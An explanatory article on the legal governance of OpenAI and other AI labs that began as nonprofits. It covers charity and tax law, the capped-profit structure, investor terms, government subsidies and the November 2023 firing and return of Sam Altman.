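# Governance of AI labs that began as nonprofits and seek outside capital

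## What law governs a nonprofit that builds AI and wants investors?

A nonprofit AI lab operates under a charter that commits it to a public purpose rather than to making a profit for owners. Building the most capable systems costs billions of dollars, more than donors have so far given, so such a lab tends to look for investors, who expect a return. How much of the original commitment remains after they invest depends partly on the lab's founding documents and partly on the law. In the United States, state governments charter corporations and supervise charities. The federal government decides which of them pay tax, and federal securities rules apply to any company that sells shares to the public.

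Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded it in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. That nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and still controls the business, OpenAI Group, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. No other AI charity has come near that size or gone through two attorney-general reviews and a jury trial, which revealed facts that private companies normally keep confidential. Smaller labs have also created for-profit businesses out of nonprofits, with far less attention. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, came out of the nonprofit Ought in 2023 and is now a for-profit company with a stated public benefit.

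### A purpose in place of owners

State law creates nonprofit corporations and sets most of their rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a nonprofit typically has no shareholders, generally may not distribute its assets to the people who control it, and must use them for its purpose. It may still make money. A nonprofit hospital, for example, can end the year with a surplus but cannot pay it out as a dividend.

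California's charity registry holds a copy of OpenAI's founding papers, filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, states the corporation's purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, and adds that the technology "will benefit the public". The corporation may not issue capital stock, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use. Under the bylaws, the directors in office are the only members, and only members may elect or remove a director. The certificate provides for no members, but under either document outsiders have no vote and the board chooses its own successors. In 2017 the three directors were Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark.

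OpenAI's founders chose to make it a public charity because they believed that would be the most effective vehicle for the mission, according to a letter from OpenAI (2025) to California's attorney general. A charity has no shares to sell, so it usually raises investment through a for-profit subsidiary, which investors can own part of without owning any of the charity. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that a charity may set up such companies to bring in capital it could not raise itself, and that OpenAI's board did so after concluding that gifts and grants would not be enough.

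The tax treatment then depends heavily on who controls the joint business. Aprill and her co-authors describe a 2004 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling on a venture that a university and a video-training firm owned equally, with each choosing three of its six directors. The university kept its tax exemption, in part because it alone approved the curriculum, the teaching materials and the instructors. In a 2003 case about a Texas hospital system, a federal appeals court was willing to presume that a partnership serves the charity's purpose as long as the charity keeps control. Neither precedent fits OpenAI closely. The university's venture was a minor part of its activities, while OpenAI's subsidiary came to conduct nearly all of OpenAI's.

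Formal control may also have little effect in practice. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), Horwitz doubted that a nonprofit which only appoints the company's directors and decides whether to go public can hold the company to the nonprofit's purpose. Axios added that the company pays those directors and that they have a financial reason to maximize its profits. The company can answer that it needs revenue to pay for engineers and computing power, and that humanity gains nothing if a rival without a mission wins. This is reasonable, but it could justify almost any commercial decision. As Aprill and colleagues point out, keeping the world safe from AI is hard to measure, so an outsider will struggle to show that the company has stopped pursuing it.

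A charity that wants to stop being a nonprofit has fewer options. It can sell its assets at fair market value, but the proceeds remain charitable money. Delaware bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, the for-profit form that OpenAI Group now has. A charity chartered in California can convert into a business only if the attorney general consents in writing and all its charitable assets go to another charity.

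### Tax exemption and the ban on private benefit

A nonprofit corporation must qualify for exemption from federal income tax, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. That section covers charitable, scientific and educational organizations and lets donors deduct their gifts. OpenAI obtained this status on 3 November 2016. The code divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities, which draw broad public support, and private foundations, which depend on a few donors and face stricter rules.

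An exempt organization must be "organized and operated exclusively" for an exempt purpose. The IRS tests the founding documents and the actual conduct separately, and it reads "exclusively" to mean "primarily", so an insubstantial amount of other activity does no harm. Two prohibitions follow, and people often confuse them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) sets them side by side:

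- Private inurement means that an insider, someone with control or influence over the organization, takes a share of its earnings or assets. The ban is absolute.
- Private benefit means that the organization serves any private interest, an insider's or a stranger's. The IRS tolerates it when it is incidental to the public good the organization does.

A charity may still deal with insiders on fair terms. Under the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), founders and directors may receive reasonable pay, or market value for what they sell to the charity. The test is whether those in control guarded the charity's interests at every stage and dealt with related parties as they would with strangers. A deal that profits the charity can still fail the test if its purpose was to enrich an insider. This rule matters when the directors of an AI charity hold stakes in its subsidiary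 or in firms that do business with it.

The harshest penalty, loss of the exemption, punishes the charity for what its insiders did, so in 1996 Congress added a tax on the insiders themselves. If a public charity overpays an executive by $1 million, the executive owes 25 percent of the excess, or $250,000, and another $2 million if he does not correct the transaction in time. A director who knowingly approved the overpayment owes 10 percent of the excess, capped at $20,000 per transaction, which is a weak deterrent when billions are at stake.

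Aprill and colleagues note that under federal tax law, the IRS can ensure that a charity's assets stay dedicated to a valid exempt purpose, but it generally does not require the charity to keep the same one. An organization can report a change of purpose on its annual return, so a lab that gave up safe AI for science scholarships, for example, could stay exempt. State law is what can hold the lab to the purpose its founders chose.

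### Who holds the directors to the purpose

Responsibility falls first on the directors, who have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes two. The duty of care requires directors to be as attentive as an ordinarily prudent person would be in the same position. This includes reading the accounts, attending meetings, making inquiries, and voting on their own judgment instead of management's. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the charity's best interest and not seek personal gain from it. For example, a director may rent office space to the charity below the market rate, but only after the other directors have learned all the facts and approved the lease without counting his vote. A director who breaches either duty may have to repay the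 loss personally.

The guide covers charities chartered in California, but OpenAI is chartered in Delaware. The same two duties apply there, and Aprill and her co-authors interpret them as owed to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. On that interpretation, a benefit to OpenAI Group's shareholders is not enough reason for a Foundation director to approve a deal.

A charity has no shareholders to complain, so the attorney general, a state's chief law officer, can sue on behalf of the public the charity exists to serve. For OpenAI, that public is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Government Code *Section 12598* (2024) gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. The office can audit a charity, sue to recover money, and ask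 a court to remove directors or dissolve the organization. California's authority over OpenAI comes from the assets and business it has there, while Delaware alone governs its internal affairs, such as the make-up of its board.

How hard an attorney general presses a nonprofit depends largely on choice and budget. California's investigators settle many cases informally and keep their findings confidential unless they bring a formal action. In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" toward nonprofits and expected depleted budgets to keep regulators from weighing in effectively. Delaware's attorney general put more effort into OpenAI's restructuring than that forecast suggested, spending more than a year on it and hiring her own financial adviser.

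Few others have standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. California lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue, along with anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets. In Delaware, only members can sue on a charity's behalf, and OpenAI's 2015 bylaws made its directors the members. An ordinary donor gives up control of the donated money and usually can't sue, though a court may in rare cases allow another private party to do so. Musk, a former OpenAI donor and director, sued despite these limits.

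### Three kinds of corporation

In discussions of OpenAI, "public benefit corporation" (PBC) has its Delaware meaning, a for-profit company that must weigh a public benefit against its shareholders' returns. California uses the same term for a charity. The PBC column below follows the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

| | Ordinary corporation | PBC (Delaware) | Nonprofit charity |
|---|---|---|---|
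| Purpose | Any lawful business, normally for profit | Profit, plus a public benefit that its charter names | A charitable purpose that its charter names |
| Owners | Shareholders | Shareholders | None |
| Directors' duties | Care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders | Care and loyalty, while balancing shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit | Care and loyalty to the corporation in light of its charitable purpose |
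| Who can sue | Shareholders | Over the balance: holders of 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less | The attorney general, directors and members; others rarely |
| What it must publish | Little while private; regular reports once listed | The same. It also owes shareholders a report on the public benefit every two years, which it need not make public | An annual tax return with executives' pay, and filings with state charity regulators |

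### Two meanings of "public funding"

Writers on AI labs use "public funding" to mean two unrelated things. One is money raised on the public stock markets, which a company first does through an initial public offering (IPO). The buyers are private individuals and funds who receive shares, hope for a return, and have a legal right to extensive information about the company.

The other kind is government money, which comes through grants, loans or purchases. In July 2025, for instance, the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI a $200 million contract. A government that pays by contract gets the work and whatever terms it negotiated, but no shares. In January 2025, President Trump presented the Stargate data-center project, estimated to cost $500 billion, but the partners (OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX) planned to fund it themselves. Neither kind of public money can buy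 a stake in the OpenAI Foundation, because the foundation has no stakes to sell.

### OpenAI from 2015 to December 2026

- **8 December 2015:** The founders incorporate OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit.
- **7 January 2016:** The nonprofit receives its first assets.
- **3 November 2016:** The IRS recognizes it as tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3).
- **2018:** Musk leaves the board.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary that caps investors' returns.
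- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft announces a further $10 billion over several years.
- **November 2023:** The board removes Altman as chief executive and reinstates him five days later.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion; Delaware's attorney general opens a review of its restructuring plans.
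- **December 2024:** OpenAI proposes to turn the subsidiary into a PBC outside the nonprofit's control.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI raises $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI announces a new plan that keeps the nonprofit in control.
- **27 October 2025:** OpenAI and California's attorney general sign a memorandum of commitments.
- **28 October 2025:** Delaware's attorney general declares no objection, and OpenAI announces the recapitalization: 26% of OpenAI Group for the Foundation, 27% for Microsoft, 47% for employees and other investors.
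- **March 2026:** OpenAI closes a funding round at a valuation of $852 billion.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their partnership, and Microsoft stops being the exclusive cloud provider.
- **May 2026:** A jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late.
- **8 June 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it has confidentially filed for an IPO.
- **September 2026:** Altman rules out a listing in 2026 and cites safety work, as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports; Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, gives the new window.
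- **December 2026:** OpenAI Group remains a private company.

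## What did OpenAI promise, and how did raising money strain the promises?

Between 2015 and 2019, OpenAI made its main commitments in a corporate certificate, a published charter and contracts with investors. These documents differ mostly in who can enforce them. An attorney general can sue over a breach of the certificate. The charter is a policy statement with no counterparty to enforce it. Generally, only the parties to the contracts can sue over them. The contracts held the most precise promises, including a limit on investors' profits, but they were also the easiest to undo because the parties could agree to replace them.

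### The certificate and the Charter

The certificate of incorporation dedicates OpenAI's property to its purposes and states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". None of its income or assets may go to the benefit of a director, an officer or any other private person. Like any charity, OpenAI may still pay fair salaries and own a profitable subsidiary.

OpenAI can change its purpose by amending its certificate. Under the bylaws it filed in California, the directors are the only members and vote on any amendment. The 2015 purpose concerned AI technology in general, which the corporation would "seek to open source" when applicable. By April 2025, the purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal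 experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. The certificate still banned private gain.

The new wording came from the Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, doing the research needed to make AGI safe, staying at the leading edge of AI capabilities, and cooperating with other institutions. It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity.

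The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. In 2019 OpenAI told its investors it was willing to merge with such an organization even if their payouts fell to zero.

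OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise seems hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded its chief rival, Anthropic, with safety as a stated reason, and the two companies now compete for the same customers and investors. OpenAI could say that Anthropic doesn't meet the conditions, and no outside body has the job of checking.

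It is also unclear whether the promise to stop and assist still holds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI's work, and the promise is not one of them. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change the principles and committed to being open about when and why. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and it still included the promise.

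OpenAI retreated from at least one early aim before it had any outside investors. In its 2017 registration with California, it hoped to "openly share its plans and capabilities". In its Charter a year later, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, a reason that a pure charity might also have given.

### How the mission's wording changed

In the same 2017 registration, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it wanted to help the world build safe AI. Versions of both ideas stayed in its federal tax filings for years. The filing for 2023 described the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. The filing for 2024 described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity,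 and did not mention safety or financial return.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, drew attention to the loss of "safely", and Fortune (2026) quoted his view that it shows OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The loss is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the 2024 wording is nearly the same as the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which also omits the word. Both the Charter and Altman's 2026 text deal with safety in a separate section.

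The other deletion matters more because it reflects a change in OpenAI's circumstances. By the end of 2024, OpenAI did need to generate a financial return. It had accepted billions of dollars from investors who expected one, on terms that penalized it if it kept their profits capped.

Neither deletion changed anyone's legal duties, because the directors' obligations come from the certificate and state law, not from the mission line on a tax return. A court or an attorney general could still treat the wording as evidence of how the directors understood OpenAI's purpose.

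### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but according to Not for Private Gain, donors gave $130.5 million. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the best systems required far more computing power than it had planned for, and that it would need billions of dollars. Altman later said that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough as a nonprofit, and so needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

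The compromise was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that OpenAI (2019) announced in March of that year and called a "capped-profit" company. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. OpenAI's version worked as follows:

1. The nonprofit controlled the partnership as general partner. Investors and employees became limited partners.
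2. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance, expressed as a multiple of the money invested. For the first round the multiple was 100.
3. If the partnership made a profit, it could reinvest the money or pay it out. Only directors of the nonprofit who held no stake in the partnership could vote on payouts.
4. A limited partner collected payouts until they reached the cap. Anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

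First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could keep up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million. If the share came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies ever created.

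TechCrunch used the same $10 million example in 2019 and reported concern that the new company might be no different from other AI startups. A speaker on Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose*, a podcast episode about OpenAI, called a hundredfold return "almost infinite". OpenAI replied that, if it succeeded, it expected AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees. Altman said in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture all the future value in the universe, and that one group of investors should not have it.

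OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, reports that OpenAI negotiated these individually and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Under a fivefold cap, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $50 million. But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and grow about sixfold in ten, and each increase would reduce what the nonprofit might receive.

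All investors and employees also signed agreements that put the partnership's duty to the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI kept this language when it moved the business into a limited liability company. Not for Private Gain quotes a notice in an operating agreement under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The same notice opens OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company people used to hold interests in OpenAI's profits. It warns that the company may never make a profit and may spend its cash on research without owing members anything. According to ProMarket, the investor agreements also described contributions as best viewed "in the spirit of a donation".

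These clauses mainly protected the board. An investor who complained that OpenAI had spent its profits on safety research would have had a very weak case, but the clauses gave the public no right to demand that OpenAI spend the money that way. Of the parties to the contracts, only the nonprofit had a clear reason to enforce the mission, and its board was also responsible for raising the money. Employees had limited freedom to object because, under the Aestas agreement, those who left lost their units unless they signed a general release of claims within 60 days. OpenAI gave up this practice in 2024 after it became public.

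OpenAI also promised that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors would hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. It called the others independent, meaning only that they had no equity in the for-profit, so an independent director could still invest in OpenAI's suppliers or customers. Three of the eight directors on the first board under the new structure were employees, and the charitable foundation of a fourth, Reid Hoffman, was one of the first investors.

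### What each round asked for

Investors before 2024 accepted OpenAI's structure, at least formally. From October 2024 they made their money depend on changing it.

| Round | Amount and valuation | Main terms that bear on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | A capped return and a preferred role in selling technology short of AGI; no board seat |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion over several years | A larger share of capped profits; no rights to AGI |
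| Several investors, October 2024 | $6.6 billion at $157 billion | Reportedly turns into debt unless OpenAI restructures within two years |
| SoftBank and others, April 2025 | $40 billion at $300 billion | Reportedly falls to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructures by the end of 2025 |
| Several investors, March 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | Shares without profit caps |
| UAE investors, Coatue and others, open in December 2026 | Up to $20 billion sought at $1.25 trillion | OpenAI gains an option to lease computing capacity in the UAE region |

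Microsoft's first investment affected OpenAI's priorities more than its legal form. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would focus exclusively on developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Four months later it made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing whatever it built before AGI. When Fortune (2019) asked OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman about the apparent contradiction, he said that OpenAI could license its technology but was not obliged to, and that licensing would pay for the work on AGI. He also said OpenAI would refuse any license contrary to the mission, a safeguard that by this account depended on the board's willingness to turn down revenue.

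Sources disagree about the limit on Microsoft's profit. The Fletcher School at Tufts puts the cap at 100 times the initial investment. But Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round, to which that cap applied, and OpenAI had said it expected lower caps for later rounds, so the Fletcher figure is probably too high.

The 2023 deal was much larger. According to press accounts at the time, Microsoft would get 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49 percent after that, up to a cap. By 2024 Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft had influence because OpenAI depended on its money and data centers.

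Microsoft's contract excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had achieved it. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's claim to newer technology, so the board had a powerful right on paper. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, therefore had a strong reason to want to avoid a declaration or to negotiate the clause away. Under the deal that accompanied the October 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft's rights last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

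As late as May 2023, Altman presented the structure to Congress as a protection, testifying that it kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He cited the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority, the caps on profit, and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit. Seventeen months later, OpenAI accepted money on the condition that it remove one of these features.

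In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms described by Fortune and the Fletcher School. The money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more traditional company whose investors could own shares without caps on their profits. The reported deadline was two years. Debt, unlike equity, has to be repaid, so keeping the caps would have put a serious burden on OpenAI, which was losing money.

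SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, added to the financial pressure on OpenAI to restructure. Its group agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, with $10 billion in April and the rest at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by then, the total was to fall to $20 billion. Keeping its existing structure would therefore have turned $6.6 billion from the earlier round into debt and withheld $20 billion from this one.

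OpenAI's leaders helped create this pressure. They accepted both sets of terms before either attorney general had agreed to a restructuring, and the directors then had to weigh the charity's interests with $26.6 billion affected by their decision. A director could honestly decide that losing the money would hurt the mission more than losing the caps. But it is difficult to call that an independent judgment about the caps, because the company had already agreed to pay a penalty for keeping them.

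The investors' reported conditions concerned the profit caps and the form of the investment. The conditions did not clearly require the nonprofit to give up control, although OpenAI proposed that in December 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the proposal and kept the nonprofit in control. The investors stayed, and SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025.

By the March 2026 funding round, the caps were gone and OpenAI could offer ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), more than 900 times what donors gave to the nonprofit. That difference is one of the better arguments that large investors wanted the change, though enthusiasm for AI had also grown enormously since 2019.

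In its next funding round, OpenAI cut both the valuation and the amount it sought. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion, shortly after postponing its stock listing (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). OpenAI first sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and lowered it in October. Sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut the amount to about $20 billion and that some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks (as summarized in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

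A week later, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The round was still incomplete on 1 December, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

With the caps gone, investors' complaints shifted to OpenAI's finances. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that investors were frustrated by how little OpenAI revealed about its finances and worried by how fast it was spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. In September it had told investors to expect annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before.

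This kind of pressure can help a charity's beneficiaries as well as its investors, since both need accurate numbers. It can also push a company to cut work that earns nothing, including much safety research. The reported terms of the round do not affect the nonprofit's control. But a company that needs new money every few months has less freedom to delay a profitable product than one with cash in reserve, whatever its charter allows.

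### Government money

OpenAI has also sought help from governments, mainly to lower the cost of data centers. By November 2025, Altman counted about $1.4 trillion in commitments for computing power over eight years, while OpenAI's revenue was running at around $20 billion a year. Lenders would charge high interest to finance that gap unless someone else took on part of the risk.

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would help OpenAI get financing. When a government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the borrower gets a lower interest rate. Taxpayers take the loss if the project fails, and normally receive little more than a fee if it succeeds.

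Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. The one exception he gave was that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

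The retraction did not cover subsidies in general. On 27 October 2025, the day it signed its memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI had written to the White House science office to ask for a broader Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. The credit covers 35 percent of qualifying investment in chip factories, and OpenAI wanted it to include AI data centers, AI server makers, and grid equipment such as transformers. OpenAI also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

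Unlike a guarantee for one company, a credit that every company can claim doesn't require officials to pick a winner or decide whether OpenAI is too important to fail. Still, OpenAI and its partners would have been among the main beneficiaries, because few companies planned to build as much as they did.

Neither a credit nor a guarantee would have given the government shares, a vote or a say over safety, unless Congress attached conditions. As the beneficiary of OpenAI's charity, the public was already supposed to gain if the company succeeded. Under a guarantee, it would also have paid if the company failed, with no more control than before. In his 2026 principles, Altman wrote that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates, but he did not propose a public stake in OpenAI.

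A foreign state may get a stake in OpenAI through the late-2026 round. The largest backers will likely be from the United Arab Emirates, among them MGX, a state-backed fund. OpenAI promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which makes a government fund from an absolute monarchy an awkward partner. MGX's formal influence would be small. Even if it bought the entire $20 billion offering, it would own about 1.6 percent of OpenAI Group, and only the Foundation's special shares carry the right to appoint directors. The lease option could matter more over time, because OpenAI would depend on another country's permission to keep running its models in data centers there.

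### Did the mission need the money on these terms?

OpenAI defends taking investment by arguing that its mission requires scale. Altman said in 2022 that the founders had not expected massive scale to be so important, and that by 2019 they realized they needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. According to the Charter, OpenAI must be at the leading edge to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". If both points are right, a charity that refused investment would have kept its principles but lost its influence over how AGI turns out. In his 2026 principles, Altman uses the same reasoning to justify buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, with the goal of cheap AI for everyone.

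Critics argue that OpenAI let the means of pursuing its mission displace the mission itself. In January 2024, before investors had attached any condition about restructuring, Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, arguing that OpenAI might have failed in its charitable purpose. Not for Private Gain made a more detailed case a year later. Its signatories pointed out that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had said in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach a good outcome, and Brockman had once said that the goal was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. If so, the need to stay ahead of competitors cannot by itself justify whatever terms investors ask for.

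OpenAI seems to have needed outside capital, since donors gave a small fraction of what it eventually spent and no charity has financed a leading AI lab on gifts alone. It is much less certain that OpenAI needed these particular terms. Microsoft committed more than $13 billion under a profit cap, with no board seat and no rights to AGI, so the structure did not prevent very large investments. OpenAI can reply that Microsoft also gained a cloud customer and technology for its own products, which a purely financial investor would not get, and that by 2024 such investors could buy uncapped shares in its competitors. It may be right, but it never tested this by offering a higher cap or a slower schedule and publishing the response.

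Investors were apparently willing to accept a charity's control of OpenAI as long as the charity no longer stood to collect most of the money. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, stayed outside the for-profit under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). But the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps and, as Not for Private Gain recorded that November, received a 26 percent stake and a warrant, a right to more shares later.

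## What did the firing and return of Sam Altman show?

The nonprofit controls OpenAI through its power to choose and dismiss the people who run the business. Its board has used that power against the chief executive once, when it fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but it could not make OpenAI's employees, investors and main supplier accept the decision.

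### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, so four critics of Altman would not have been enough to remove him. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left for unrelated reasons, and four became a majority of the remaining six. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, which a reader posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had been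 waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors told Altman of his removal on a video call a few minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced publicly, without giving examples, that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

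Over the weekend several investors, including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital, pushed for Altman's return. He came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati wanted to rehire him. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologized for his part in the firing.

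The board agreed to rehire Altman late on 21 November. OpenAI published the main terms a week later. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. The new directors promised an independent review.

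At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Many chief executives would want the same, but the directors he insisted on replacing were supposed to supervise him on behalf of a charity. In exchange, he accepted an investigation and a board that, for a few months, did not include him.

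### Why the decision did not hold

Most of OpenAI's value was in the knowledge of employees who could leave. Employees who threaten to quit usually have to find new jobs one by one, which makes the threat less believable. Microsoft removed that difficulty by offering to hire the staff as a group. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its pre-AGI technology, so the work could have continued there with little interruption. The nonprofit would have kept its charter and the OpenAI name but had almost nobody left to pursue the mission.

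The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which gave many of the staff a chance to sell shares for cash, and the firing put the sale in doubt. The three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, as the board had pointed out in its statement. This left them free to put the mission first, but it also meant that they were risking only other people's money.

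Employees signed the letter for different reasons, so it is poor evidence of what they thought of Altman. Some were loyal to him, and some wanted the share sale to go ahead. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied in testimony that he had demanded it. He said Microsoft asked the board for clarity and prepared to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. The dispute matters less than it seems, because Microsoft's job offer gave the employees leverage whether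 or not Nadella made any demand.

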